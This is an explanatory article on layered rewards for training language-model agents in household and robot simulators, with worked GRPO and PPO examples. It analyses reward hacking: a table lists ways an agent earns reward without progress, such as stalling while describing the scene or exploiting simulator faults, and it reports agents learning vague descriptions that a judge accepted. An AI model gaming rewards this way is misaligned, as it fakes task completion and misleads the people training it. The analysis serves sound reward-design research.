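# Layered rewards for training language-model agents in simulated environments, and how agents exploit them

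## Language-model agents, simulators and reward

A language-model agent is a language model, with or without vision, that acts in an environment by writing actions as text and reading the environment's responses. For household and workshop tasks, the environment is usually a simulator, a program that tracks every object in a virtual room and computes the effects of each action. Developers train these agents by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt with a number called the reward, and an optimiser adjusts the model to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely.

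The simplest reward is 1 for a finished task and 0 otherwise. This reward is sparse, so a model that rarely finishes learns very little from it. Designers therefore add rewards for valid output, handling the right objects or completing part of the task, and the sum is a layered reward. Each added reward is a proxy reward, a measurable signal that training uses in place of what the designer wants. An agent can learn to earn proxy rewards without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking or exploitation.

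### Heating a chicken wing

*EmboMatrix* (Lei, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that generates household tasks and trains language models on them. In one test, a robot has to heat a chicken wing in a microwave. Like every task, this one consists of a scene, an instruction and a set of goal predicates, which are true-or-false conditions on the simulator's state, such as "the chicken is inside the microwave". The model receives the instruction, descriptions of the scene and of what the robot can do, and a rule for formatting its answer. It then writes a list of actions from a library of 13, which includes moving to an object, picking it up, placing it, opening and closing things, and switching them on.

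Lei and colleagues compared three models on this task. GPT-4o had the robot fetch the wing and carry it to the microwave but not open the door, and scored 0. DeepSeek-R1 opened the door and put the wing inside but never switched the microwave on, and scored 0.5. EmboBrain-7B, the team's own model, opened the door, inserted the wing, closed the door and switched on the power, and scored 1. All three action lists look reasonable to a reader, and only running them exposed the faults. DeepSeek-R1's 0.5 is partial credit; a sparse reward would have given both failures the same score.

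In this system the model writes its whole list before anything moves, so it cannot react to a door that turns out to be shut. Many other agents work in turns, each consisting of the agent's reasoning and action followed by the environment's reply. *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) introduced text games that work this way. When the agent opens a drawer, the game lists what is in it, and when the agent successfully heats an object, the game confirms that the object is hot. A failed command returns only "Nothing happens", whatever the cause, and Shridhar and colleagues observed that agents with no randomness in their choices tended to repeat the same failed command. A rollout is one complete attempt, from the first action to the end.

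### What the simulator knows and what the agent sees

The state is everything the simulator keeps track of. Shridhar and colleagues store it as a list of predicates. When the player stands at a closed microwave with a mug in it, the list records that the player is at the microwave, the mug is in the microwave, the microwave is closed, and the microwave can be opened. The command to open it replaces "closed" with "open" and leaves the other entries unchanged. To test whether a goal holds, a checker looks up the relevant entries. A checker that reads the simulator's internal state in this way is called a state check.

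The agent observes only part of the simulator's state, an arrangement called a partially observable Markov decision process. In ALFWorld, it receives a few lines of text about its present location and the effect of its last action, so it is not told about a mug inside a closed microwave. It has to search for the mug and remember which drawers it has already checked. In image-based simulators, the observation is a camera picture, with the same limitation. The agent and the checker therefore work from different information. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) note in *When the World Is the Test Suite* that simulator-state predicates may use quantities that a robot cannot observe. They contrast these predicates with learned judges, which are trained models that decide from images or other records whether an attempt succeeded.

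*EmbodiedBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual formal version. The agent has an instruction $L$ and a history $h_t$ of its past actions and observations. Its policy $\pi(a_t \mid L, h_t)$, here the language model itself, gives the probability that it chooses action $a_t$ next. The reward $r_t$ is 1 if the current state satisfies the instruction and 0 otherwise. An episode ends when the agent completes the task or reaches a step limit, which Shridhar and colleagues set at 50 in training.

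Adding up the rewards of an episode gives the return. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ERA*, write the quantity that training should maximise as the expected value of

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\tau} \gamma^{t} r_t$$

where $\tau$ is the last step and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number no greater than 1 that makes later rewards worth less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, heating the wing at step 20 is worth about 0.82 and heating it at step 50 about 0.61, so the agent has a mild reason to hurry.

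### High-level and low-level actions

A high-level action such as "open the microwave" doesn't specify where the handle is or how the arm should reach it, so other software works out the movements. In the embodied version of ALFWorld, for instance, a command to go somewhere starts a path planner, which produces the individual steps and turns.

A low-level action is a command a robot can execute directly. Yang and colleagues describe a typical arm command as seven numbers: three for how far the hand moves along each axis, three for how it rotates, and one for whether the gripper is open or closed. To make these commands easier for a language model to write, they divide each position axis into 100 bins and each angle into 120. A complete action looks like [57, 61, 20, 10, 60, 25, 1]. A small error in any of the first six numbers can make the gripper miss the object.

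High-level simulation can skip much of the physics. When EmboMatrix executes a common action such as placing an object, it first checks preconditions, such as whether the robot is holding the object near the target. It then puts the object in a precomputed resting position without simulating the movement. Together with better scheduling across machines, this shortcut reduced the average simulation time from 3.48 to 0.07 seconds per rollout. An agent trained this way learns which steps a task needs and in what order, but not how to grasp objects.

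### The environments

**ALFWorld** turns tasks from ALFRED, an earlier dataset of household tasks in a 3D simulator, into text games. It has 3,553 training tasks of six types: placing an object somewhere, examining one under a lamp, placing two of a kind, and placing an object after cleaning, heating or cooling it. Another 134 tasks are set in rooms that don't appear in training. Each game has a matching 3D version, so an agent can be trained on text and tested on images.

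**EmbodiedBench** has 1,128 test tasks for models that accept images. Its ALFRED part, EB-ALFRED, has 300 tasks with high-level actions. The agent chooses among 171 to 298 actions, depending on the scene. It sees through the robot's camera and gets text feedback on whether an action was valid and, where possible, why it failed. EB-Manipulation has 228 tasks that use the seven-number arm command, and its prompts include marked boxes around objects and estimates of their positions. The other two parts cover navigation and rearranging objects.

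**BEHAVIOR** scenes are furnished interiors from BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark of 1,000 everyday activities. Lei and colleagues took 45 of these scenes and had language models invent new tasks suited to each. A formal task language specifies each task's objects, starting conditions and goal predicates, so every task has its own success test.

Grid puzzles such as **Sokoban** are much smaller. The player moves around a grid and pushes boxes onto marked squares but cannot pull them. A box pushed into the wrong corner can't be moved out, so one wrong move can make a puzzle unsolvable many steps before the episode ends. The whole state fits in a few lines of text and success is easy to check, so training on these puzzles takes little compute.

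### Language models and simulated robots in late 2026

Scores in this field go out of date quickly. GPT-4o, the best model that Yang and colleagues tested on low-level manipulation in 2025, averaged 28.9%. By November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) had reported on models that controlled a whole simulated humanoid with 29 joints by writing and running code. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice episodes, kept its notes and programs, and then attempted ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 test episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

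The results varied widely by task. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode without disturbing a package on the way. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine. Performance also depends heavily on the interface. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team had earlier found that models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly and did much better when they supervised a pretrained controller.

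Physical robots remain harder for language models to control. According to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), language models now hold the top two places in its index of robot-control systems, yet the best of them fully completes only one in ten of the hardest tasks on one real-robot benchmark. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115 in model usage. Playground suspects that developers have begun fine-tuning their models for robots, because the newest top models score far above what their coding ability predicts. This guess is reasonable, but Playground concedes that its public results cannot identify the cause.

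A model that is competent in text may not be competent in a simulated body. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude models on the same everyday situations in writing and in control of a simulated robot. The models behaved well in nearly all the written versions, but when controlling the robot they often failed to understand their surroundings. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to bring out failures, so the rate is a poor guide to ordinary use.

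Published training experiments use much smaller models than these. Lei and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model that solved 5.5% of the tasks in their own test set before training and 65.8% after. Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on supervised examples and then with reinforcement learning, and it reached 65.2% on EB-ALFRED and 48.3% on EB-Manipulation.

### How reward changes the model

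Both groups used policy-gradient training. The agent attempts tasks with its current policy, and the training program estimates an advantage for what it did: how much better an action or a rollout turned out than expected. The program then changes the model's weights to make actions with a positive advantage more probable and actions with a negative one less so. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the standard estimate of the direction in which to move the weights $\theta$:

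$$\hat{g} = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,\hat{A}_t\right]$$

The gradient term is the change in weights that would make action $a_t$ more likely in situation $s_t$, and the advantage $\hat{A}_t$ sets the sign and size of that change. For a language-model agent, $s_t$ is the text and images in its context. The formula does not include the designer's intentions, so if a rollout earned its reward by accident or through a fault in the checker, the update still strengthens that behaviour.

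The two algorithms most relevant here differ in how they estimate the expected return. Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, trains a second model alongside the agent, called the value function, to predict the return from any point. Suppose it predicts 0.3 when the robot stands before the closed microwave with the wing in its hand, and 0.5 once the door is open. Opening the door then has a positive advantage, even though the agent has not yet received a reward. Chen and colleagues use a version of PPO that estimates advantages for whole turns rather than for single tokens, the word fragments that a language model produces.

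PPO also limits how much one update can change the policy. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which introduced PPO, clips the ratio between an action's new and old probabilities to the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, raising a good action's probability by more than 20% doesn't increase the training objective any further, which keeps a few lucky rollouts from changing the policy too much at once.

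The value function is expensive. As *DeepSeekMath* (2024) points out, it is typically about as large as the agent itself, and it is hard to train well when the only reward comes at the very end. The paper's alternative, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, does without it. The agent attempts the same task $G$ times, and the group's average reward serves as the expectation. The advantage of rollout $i$ is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

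$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

GRPO keeps PPO's clipping and adds a penalty for moving too far from a reference copy of the model. Lei and colleagues train with GRPO and give each complete action list a single advantage, so training reinforces unnecessary steps in a successful rollout as strongly as necessary ones, such as switching on the microwave.

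A few groups of eight rollouts, worked out from the formula, show how it behaves:

| Rewards in the group | Resulting advantages |
|---|---|
| four rollouts earn 1, four earn 0 | +1.00 and −1.00 |
| one earns 1, seven earn 0 | +2.65 and −0.38 |
| all eight earn 0 | 0 for every rollout |
| one earns 0.2, seven earn 0 | +2.65 and −0.38 |
| one earns 1, one earns 0.2, six earn 0 | +2.59, +0.15 and −0.46 |

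When all eight fail, the standard deviation is zero, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, as *OR Else* (2026) does. The advantages are then all zero and the group contributes no reward signal, which is the basic difficulty with sparse rewards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation also creates a bias towards questions that the model gets nearly all right or nearly all wrong. This bias explains why a lone success is reinforced more strongly than one of four successes in a group.

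The fourth row matters most for layered rewards. Suppose a designer gives a reward of 0.2 for handling the microwave, and one rollout in a group of eight gets it without heating anything. If the other seven get zero, that rollout receives the same advantage as a lone complete success would, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the reward. The partial reward produces a small advantage only when the group also contains a complete success, as in the last row.

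## The levels of a layered reward

Designers add several kinds of partial credit to the reward for task success. They reward agents for readable output, actions that the simulator can carry out, handling the microwave, finishing parts of the task, and correct statements about the scene. With task success, these make six levels. Designers rarely use all six at once, and different designers give the same level very different weights.

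Each level's checker reads different information: the text the model wrote, the list of objects in the goal, or the simulator's state. An agent can earn a level's reward with any behaviour that produces the same result as the intended behaviour in that information, so it helps to know exactly what each checker reads.

### What each level measures

**Format.** The agent earns the format reward if a parser, a small program that turns text into commands, can read the model's output. The parser uses only the text, so a plan to put the microwave inside the chicken wing passes if the action names and punctuation are right.

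A format rule can require more than a readable action. In *VAGEN*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used grid puzzles, navigation and robot-arm tasks to train models that accept images. The agent had to write a description of the current scene, its reasoning, a prediction of the next scene and then an action, each between its own markers. The parser can't check whether the description is true, only that it is present.

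**Validity.** An action is valid if the simulator can carry it out in the current state. A program needs the state as well as the action's text to check this, because "open the microwave" is invalid if the microwave is already open. Chen and colleagues list typical violations: picking up an object while already holding one, putting down something the robot doesn't have, opening an open container, and acting on an object that is out of view.

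Designers usually penalize invalid actions. An agent can't accumulate reward by avoiding these penalties, since the best possible total from them is zero. But it can avoid them without doing anything useful, for example by repeatedly opening and closing the same drawer.

At the **relevance** level, a program compares the objects the agent handled with those the goal requires. It needs the goal and a record of the agent's actions, but it ignores what happened to the objects. If the goal requires a chicken wing, an agent that picks it up and leaves it on the floor has still handled a required object.

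**Subgoals.** A state check tests whether part of the goal is true. If the instruction is to wash an apple and put it in the refrigerator, the agent can earn a subgoal reward once the apple is clean. The designer has to choose when to check. A check at the end of the rollout gives no credit for food that the agent put in the microwave and then took out again. If the check runs after every turn, the designer must also decide whether the agent should earn the reward twice for undoing and repeating a subgoal.

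Subgoals taken from the goal predicates leave out many necessary steps. The robot has to open the microwave before it can heat anything, but an open door isn't part of the goal, so opening it earns no reward at this level. A completed subgoal also doesn't guarantee that the rest of the task is still possible. In a Sokoban puzzle with several boxes, a box on one target can block the way to another.

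**Accuracy of stated beliefs.** Many agents describe the scene before they act. The simulator has the true positions of the objects, so a checker can compare them with the description. Fixed rules or another language model must first turn the free text into facts. The comparison shows whether the description is correct, but not whether the agent used it to choose the action.

**Task success.** A state check tests whether all the goal predicates are true. This level comes closest to what the designer wants, but it checks only what the predicates cover. A robot that heats the wing but knocks a glass off the counter still earns the full reward unless a predicate covers the glass.

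### The EmboMatrix reward

Lei and colleagues use three terms, for format, relevance and goal completion:

$$r = r_f + \beta\,\lvert O_{\text{goal}} \cap O_a\rvert + \alpha \sum_k \mathbb{I}[g_k(s_H)=1]$$

The first term, $r_f$, is the format reward. In the relevance term, $O_{\text{goal}}$ is the set of objects needed for the goal and $O_a$ is the set of objects the agent's actions involve. The vertical bars denote the number of objects in both sets. In the goal term, each $g_k$ is a goal predicate and $s_H$ is the state after the last action. The indicator $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 if the predicate is true in that state and 0 otherwise. The constants $\beta$ and $\alpha$ are weights.

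Two features of the formula limit exploitation. $O_a$ is a set, so picking up the wing five times counts as handling one object. The goal term uses only the final state, so an agent gains nothing by repeatedly making a predicate true. The relevance term is looser because it doesn't require the agent to handle the objects in a sensible order or with any effect. The definition also doesn't specify whether a failed attempt counts.

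The goal term also rewards predicates that were true from the start. If a goal includes a closed microwave and the microwave begins closed, an agent that does nothing receives that part of the reward. This has little effect under GRPO, because subtracting the group mean cancels any amount that every rollout in the group receives. An agent that opens the door and leaves it open scores lower than the rest of its group, as a designer would want.

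According to the paper's appendix, output that the parser cannot read earns −1, and readable output earns 0.5. Each relevant object adds 0.2, up to a maximum of 1. The goal term is worth 30 for a complete task, divided equally among its subtasks. An agent can therefore earn at most 1.5 from format and relevance together, while completing one subtask earns 3 even in a task with ten subtasks.

Completing the whole task earns no bonus. In a task with two predicates, satisfying each one adds 15, so an agent that always satisfies only the easier one receives about half of the available reward.

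### Scoring four attempts at the chicken task

This example shows how the terms add up, using illustrative weights of 1 for format, 0.1 for $\beta$ and 1 for $\alpha$. The goal objects are the chicken wing and the microwave, and the two goal predicates are that the wing is inside the microwave and that the wing is hot.

| Rollout | Format | Relevance | Goal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The output is malformed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
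| The robot handles both objects but leaves the door shut | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| The robot puts the wing inside but doesn't heat it | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 2.2 |
| The robot completes the task | 1 | 0.2 | 2 | 3.2 |

The malformed output earns no relevance reward even if it mentions both objects, because the simulator has no actions to run. The other three rollouts correspond to the attempts by GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and EmboBrain-7B.

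The next table treats these four rollouts as one GRPO group and gives their advantages under three rewards: 1 for success and 0 otherwise, the illustrative weights, and the weights that Lei and colleagues used. With Lei and colleagues' weights, the four total rewards are −1, 0.9, 15.9 and 30.9.

| Rollout | Success only | Illustrative weights | EmboMatrix weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed output | −0.58 | −1.39 | −0.98 |
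| Door left shut | −0.58 | −0.38 | −0.84 |
| Wing inside, not heated | −0.58 | +0.46 | +0.33 |
| Task complete | +1.73 | +1.31 | +1.49 |

A success-only reward gives all three failures the same score. Both layered rewards rank the attempts sensibly, but they separate the failures by different amounts. Under the illustrative weights, leaving the door shut scores about 1.0 above malformed output. Under the EmboMatrix weights, the gap is only 0.15 because the 30 points for the goal account for most of the standard deviation.

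The third rollout has a positive advantage under both layered rewards, so this update makes the agent more likely to put the wing inside and stop there. That is useful while most attempts are worse. If two of the other three rollouts had completed the task and one had left the door shut, the third rollout's reward would be below the group mean, and training would discourage stopping there.

### How stages arise from a fixed sum

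Lei and colleagues' reward is a fixed sum, and the appendix gives constant weights and no schedule for changing them. They call it "a dynamic, multi-stage curriculum" that moves from format to relevance to goal completion, although a curriculum normally changes what it teaches over time.

Stages can still arise, partly because some levels depend on others. An agent has to produce readable output before it can handle an object, and it usually has to handle an object before it can make a goal predicate true. GRPO makes the stages more pronounced, because only reward differences within a group produce an advantage.

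Early in training with the EmboMatrix weights, a group of eight rollouts might contain four that are malformed and four that are readable but otherwise useless, so the model learns only format from the update. Once all eight are readable, each receives the same 0.5, which cancels out. If one rollout then handles one relevant object and the others handle none, its 0.2 counts as much as a lone complete success would. The model now learns relevance, even though the reward weights haven't changed.

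Later, one rollout completes the task, another handles both objects but does not complete it, and six handle neither. The successful rollout gets +2.65. The one that only handled the objects gets −0.34, barely better than the −0.38 for the six that handled neither. Handling the right objects was strongly encouraged earlier but is now discouraged.

PPO can produce similar stages through its value function. When an agent reliably earns the format reward, the value function learns to predict it, so that reward adds almost nothing to the advantage.

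The stage an agent has reached depends on the task as well as on the time in training. GRPO compares attempts at the same task, so an agent may already be learning to finish easy tasks while it is still learning to write readable plans for hard ones. If no attempt at a hard task makes a predicate true, only relevance separates the readable attempts. The agent then keeps learning to handle the right objects, whether or not this brings it closer to a solution. A fixed sum cannot reduce $\beta$ after a set number of updates, as a real schedule could.

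### Results with the EmboMatrix reward

Lei and colleagues trained two models, one with 1.5 billion parameters and one with 7 billion, and tested them on two sets of 100 tasks. One set came from their own task generator, and people checked it by hand. The other came from the Embodied Agent Interface, an existing benchmark that uses BEHAVIOR tasks. Each model attempted every task ten times.

The 7-billion-parameter model's rise from 5.5% to 65.8% was on the generated tasks. On the existing benchmark, it improved from 4.1% to 62.9%. DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, scored 51.6% and 58.2%. (A caption in the paper puts EmboBrain-7B's lead on the generated tasks at 18.2 points over GPT-4o and 14.8 over DeepSeek-R1. The results themselves give 20.8 and 14.2.)

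The gains varied more than these averages suggest. On kitchen tasks such as heating and freezing food, EmboBrain-7B reached 60.1% in the generated set but only 37.7% on the existing benchmark. The smaller model rose from 3.8% to 48.7% on the generated tasks but only from 0.2% to 8.9% on the existing benchmark. Lei and colleagues attribute this to the small base model's limited ability. That may be right, but the same pattern would appear if the model had mainly learned features specific to one generator's tasks.

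The totals also reflect the whole system, including the supply of new tasks and the fast simulator. A separate comparison with and without the relevance reward supports the claim that it helped.

### An earlier design for ALFWorld

Zhai, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Vision-Language Models as Decision-Making Agents via Reinforcement Learning*, used a simpler reward. Later papers call their method RL4VLM. In ALFWorld, the agent receives after each action

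$$r_t = 50\,\mathbb{I}[\text{task complete}] + \mathbb{I}[\text{subgoal reached}] - \mathbb{I}[\text{action not admissible}]$$

An admissible action is one that the game allows in the current state. For example, the agent can put a pillow on an armchair only after picking up a pillow. At every turn, the prompt lists the admissible actions, about 50 in one kitchen, with an instruction to choose one. The model could therefore avoid the penalty by copying an action from the list.

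This design has no format level. When the program can't find an action in the model's output, it picks a random legal action and assigns the resulting reward to the malformed text. Read literally, the rule also exempts malformed output from the penalty for inadmissible actions, because the substitute is always legal. Malformed output therefore wastes turns but doesn't directly reduce the agent's reward.

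How often an agent can collect a reward matters as much as the reward's size. Success is worth 50 times as much as a subgoal, but the formula does not specify that each subgoal is rewarded only once. If an agent received a point for every step that ended in a subgoal state, it could stay there and collect almost 50 points in a 50-step episode, about as much as for success.

The results were modest by current standards. Reinforcement learning raised a 7-billion-parameter model's success rate on ALFWorld from 17.7%, after supervised training, to 21.7% at its peak. Zhai and colleagues note that ALFWorld has many kinds of task and a large set of actions. They saw bigger gains on their card and number games.

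One of those games rewards progress without subgoals. The agent moves a number up or down by 1 until it matches a target. It earns 1 for reaching the target and loses 1 for any move that doesn't bring the number closer. This works because the distance to the target is known exactly and every good move reduces it. Household tasks rarely have such a measure. For example, a robot that has to fetch a plate from another room may need to walk away from the table where the plate belongs.

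### A reward for every turn

Chen and colleagues also give rewards during the rollout, but they pay for each subgoal only the first time the agent reaches it. The reward for turn $t$ is

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{success}} + r_t^{\text{subgoal}} + r_t^{\text{behaviour}}$$

The last two terms have different meanings in household and robot-arm tasks.

In the household tasks of EB-ALFRED, the agent receives 4 for success and 1 for each new subgoal it achieves. The subgoals are conditions from the simulator's formal description of the task, such as the apple being washed. The agent loses 0.5 for an invalid action, which includes any action string the simulator doesn't recognise, so this penalty also serves as a format level.

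In the robot-arm tasks of EB-Manipulation, the agent earns a reward of 3 for success and 1 for the first time the gripper comes within a set distance of each object the task involves. Chen and colleagues call this a subgoal, but it is closer to a relevance reward, because the gripper can approach a block without moving it.

The behaviour term for the arm depends on the agent's description of the scene. The simulator lists the $N$ objects on the table from left to right, each with its type and colour, and a program extracts the same kind of list from the agent's text. The program compares the two lists position by position and computes the share that match:

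$$q_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{I}[\hat{d}_i = d_i]$$

Here $d_i$ is the true type and colour of object $i$, and $\hat{d}_i$ is what the agent wrote in that position. The agent gains 0.5 if $q_t$ is above 0.75 and loses 0.5 if it is below 0.25. If the program finds no readable description, it sets $q_t$ to 0, so the agent can't avoid the penalty by omitting the description.

This measure takes little compute and needs no second model, but it scores some answers oddly. Suppose the table holds a red cube, a blue star, a green cylinder and a yellow moon. If an agent misses the cube but names the other three correctly, every object it names is in the wrong position, so it scores 0 and receives the penalty. An agent that names all four and then adds two that don't exist scores 1, because the program doesn't check anything after the fourth position.

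A larger problem is that the arm weights go against Chen and colleagues' advice that the success reward should exceed everything an agent could collect from the other terms. Their household weights follow this advice, because avoiding invalid actions earns nothing and each subgoal is rewarded only once. With the arm weights, an episode can last 15 turns, so an agent that describes the scene correctly every turn but never finishes the task can earn $15 \times 0.5 = 7.5$ from descriptions alone.

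Finishing the task ends the episode, so the agent stops receiving rewards for descriptions. An agent that describes the scene equally well but finishes on turn 5 receives $5 \times 0.5 + 3 = 5.5$, leaving aside the rewards for approaching objects. The discount factor of 0.99 lowers the totals only slightly, to about 7.0 for stalling and 5.3 for finishing. Without discounting, an agent that always describes the scene correctly gets more reward by stalling than by finishing before turn 9.

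The trained agent still completed nearly half of the arm tasks, so stalling evidently did not become its dominant behavior. One likely reason is that the model had first learned from demonstrations that end in success, so reinforcement learning started from a policy that tried to finish. Another is that the agent had to describe more than three quarters of the objects correctly to earn each bonus. Neither would prevent stalling in a stronger model trained for longer with the same reward weights.

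### Rewards for describing and predicting the scene

Wang and colleagues reward two kinds of belief: what the agent thinks the state is now and what it expects the state to be after its action. Their reward for a turn is

$$r_t = \beta_s\, m(\hat{s}_t, s_t) + \beta_w\, m(\hat{s}_{t+1}, s_{t+1}) + r_t^{\text{format}} + R(s_t, a_t)$$

The true present and next states are $s_t$ and $s_{t+1}$, and a hat marks the agent's version of each. The function $m$ gives a matching score from 0 to 1, and both weights are 0.5. The last term, $R$, is the task reward.

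In Sokoban, the agent might write that the box is directly below the player and that the player will be one square lower after the move. The simulator supplies the true grid positions before and after the move. Wang and colleagues first tried scoring the descriptions with CLIP, a model that measures how well a text fits an image, but CLIP was not sensitive enough to small differences in position. They switched to a language model, which, depending on the task, either judges directly whether the text is correct or extracts the stated positions so that a fixed rule can compare them with the true ones.

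The judge receives the true state as text, so it doesn't need to interpret the image. This removes one source of error, but the judge can still misread vague language. Wang and colleagues found that some agents learned to give generic descriptions that the judge accepted.

The prediction term could also let an agent raise its score by choosing actions with obvious results. If the agent walks into a wall in Sokoban, nothing moves, so the correct prediction is a copy of the current description, while the result of pushing a box is harder to predict. The penalty of 0.1 for each step without success would do little to discourage this strategy.

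The large reward for success and the short episodes keep that incentive small. Success earns 10, and the agent has only three turns in Sokoban, with up to three moves in each. Each turn adds 0.5 for format and up to 1 for the two beliefs combined, so an agent that never solves the puzzle can collect at most 4.5. If a designer copied these weights into a household task with 30-turn episodes, an agent could earn up to 45 points for well-formatted, accurate descriptions and only 10 for doing the task.

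Wang and colleagues also add partial credit for some tasks. In Sokoban, each box on a target earns 1 point, but their puzzles have only one box, so the agent earns this point at the same moment it solves the puzzle. For the robot arm, the reward depends on the highest stage the agent has completed, with 2 points for stage 0, 4 for stage 1 and 6 for stage 2. This favours later stages more strongly than equal rewards would, since the agent gets more for reaching a later stage than for completing the first.

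### What an agent could collect without progress

The table gives the simplest way to earn each level's reward without getting closer to the goal. For task success, this means satisfying the checker without achieving what the designer intended.

| Level | What earns the reward | What computes it | How an agent could earn it without progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Output that follows the required structure | A parser | Write a well-formed but useless action |
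| Validity | Actions that are possible in the current state, usually by avoiding a penalty | The simulator's rules | Open and close the same drawer |
| Relevance | Handling or approaching objects that the goal requires | A program that compares the agent's actions or gripper position with the goal's objects | Touch each object and stop |
| Subgoals | Making part of the goal true | A state check | Finish the easy parts only, or repeat one part if it pays more than once |
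| Stated beliefs | Correct descriptions of the present or next state | Fixed rules or a language-model judge, using the simulator's true state | Describe the scene well while stalling, or choose actions with obvious results |
| Task success | Making all goal predicates true | A state check | Satisfy the predicates in an unintended way, or use a fault in the simulator |

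## Sparse and dense reward compared

Designers accept the risks of extra reward levels mainly because an agent that never succeeds learns nothing from a reward given only for success. How much the extra levels help depends on the training algorithm and how often the model already succeeds.

### Groups in which every attempt fails

Under a success-only reward, four failed rollouts of the chicken task each earn 0, so all four advantages are 0 and the rewards add nothing to the update, even if one robot was a single button press from success and another never picked up the wing. Only GRPO's penalty for moving away from the reference model still has an effect, and it pulls the agent back towards where it started.

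If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, all $G$ attempts in a group fail with probability

$$(1-p)^G$$

Lei and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model that initially succeeded 5.5% of the time. At that rate, 64% of groups of eight attempts contain no success. Groups of 32 would reduce this to 16% but require four times as much simulation.

These figures assume that all tasks are equally hard. If the model solves one task in ten 55% of the time and never solves the other nine, its average is still 5.5%, but 90% of groups of eight contain no success. The hard tasks, from which the model could learn the most, then contribute nothing to training.

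PPO doesn't use groups, but it can run into the same problem. If nothing ever succeeds, the value function learns to predict 0 everywhere and the advantages shrink to 0. PPO may still learn more from rare successes, because one success can raise the value function's predictions for similar situations in other tasks.

*A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Ammanabrolu, 2025) compared PPO, GRPO and RLOO on TextWorld, a program that generates text adventure games of adjustable size. RLOO compares each rollout's reward with the average of the others in its group and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. A 1.5-billion-parameter model initially solved 1% of games with four rooms, six objects and an eight-step solution. PPO raised this to 59%, GRPO raised it to 2%, and RLOO lowered it to 0%.

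Groups without a success can't be the whole explanation, though. A 7-billion-parameter model started at 28% on the same games, high enough that such groups are uncommon, yet GRPO raised it only to 36%, while PPO raised it to 72%.

### How a small weight can steer the whole update

With the illustrative weights used earlier, the format and relevance rewards add 1 for readable output and 0.1 for each goal object the robot handles. In the four failed rollouts, all the output is readable and the robot handles zero, one, two and two goal objects, so the scores are 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.2. The mean is 1.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.083, which gives advantages of −1.51, −0.30, +0.90 and +0.90. Because the advantages are no longer all zero, the agent is learning again, even though it didn't heat anything in any of these rollouts.

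The weight of 0.1 has cancelled out. If the rollouts in a group differ only in $n_i$, the number of goal objects handled, each reward is $r_i = c + \beta n_i$, and

$$A_i = \frac{\beta\,(n_i - \operatorname{mean}(n))}{\beta \operatorname{std}(n)} = \frac{n_i - \operatorname{mean}(n)}{\operatorname{std}(n)}$$

With the EmboMatrix weights, the same rollouts score 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.9 and get exactly the same advantages as before. A weight of 0.001 would have almost the same effect. The update weakens only when the differences are so small that the constant in the denominator matters.

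The weights start to matter once the goal term also varies. The next table compares the case where the fourth rollout fails like the others with the case where it completes the task.

| Rollout | All four fail, either set of weights | Fourth succeeds, illustrative weights | Fourth succeeds, EmboMatrix weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handles no goal object | −1.51 | −0.69 | −0.59 |
| Handles one | −0.30 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
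| Handles both | +0.90 | −0.47 | −0.56 |
| Fourth rollout, handles both | +0.90 | +1.73 | +1.73 |

When all four attempts fail, handling one more object raises the advantage by 1.2. When the fourth attempt succeeds, handling one more object raises it by only 0.11 under the illustrative weights and 0.015 under the EmboMatrix weights. Setting the reward at 0.2 for an object and 30 for the goal therefore fixes their relative importance only in groups where the goal reward varies. In other groups, the smaller rewards that still vary determine the update, and their low weights do not reduce its size.

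One remedy is to stop dividing by the standard deviation. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) warns that the division gives groups with little variation disproportionately large gradients, and that long tasks often produce such groups. It reports that a fixed divisor of 1 stabilised training in some difficult settings. With that divisor, the advantages in the all-fail group range from −0.125 to +0.075, about a twelfth of their former size, while the successful rollout in the second column gets +1.575, so the designer's weights matter again. The drawback is that an agent with no successes, which the relevance reward was meant to help, now learns slowly from it.

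### Training with and without the added levels

To test the relevance reward, Lei and colleagues trained one agent with it and one without. The goal reward of the agent without it stayed low, while the other agent's rose quickly and ended much higher. They conclude that the relevance reward is critical to their design.

The evidence consists of the two agents' learning curves for the goal reward during training, without their success rates on the test tasks. The goal reward is a reasonable measure because it excludes the relevance points, but it is still part of what both agents were trained to maximise. Even the weaker agent earned partial credit for each goal predicate, so the experiment shows the value of adding one more level to a reward that was already dense.

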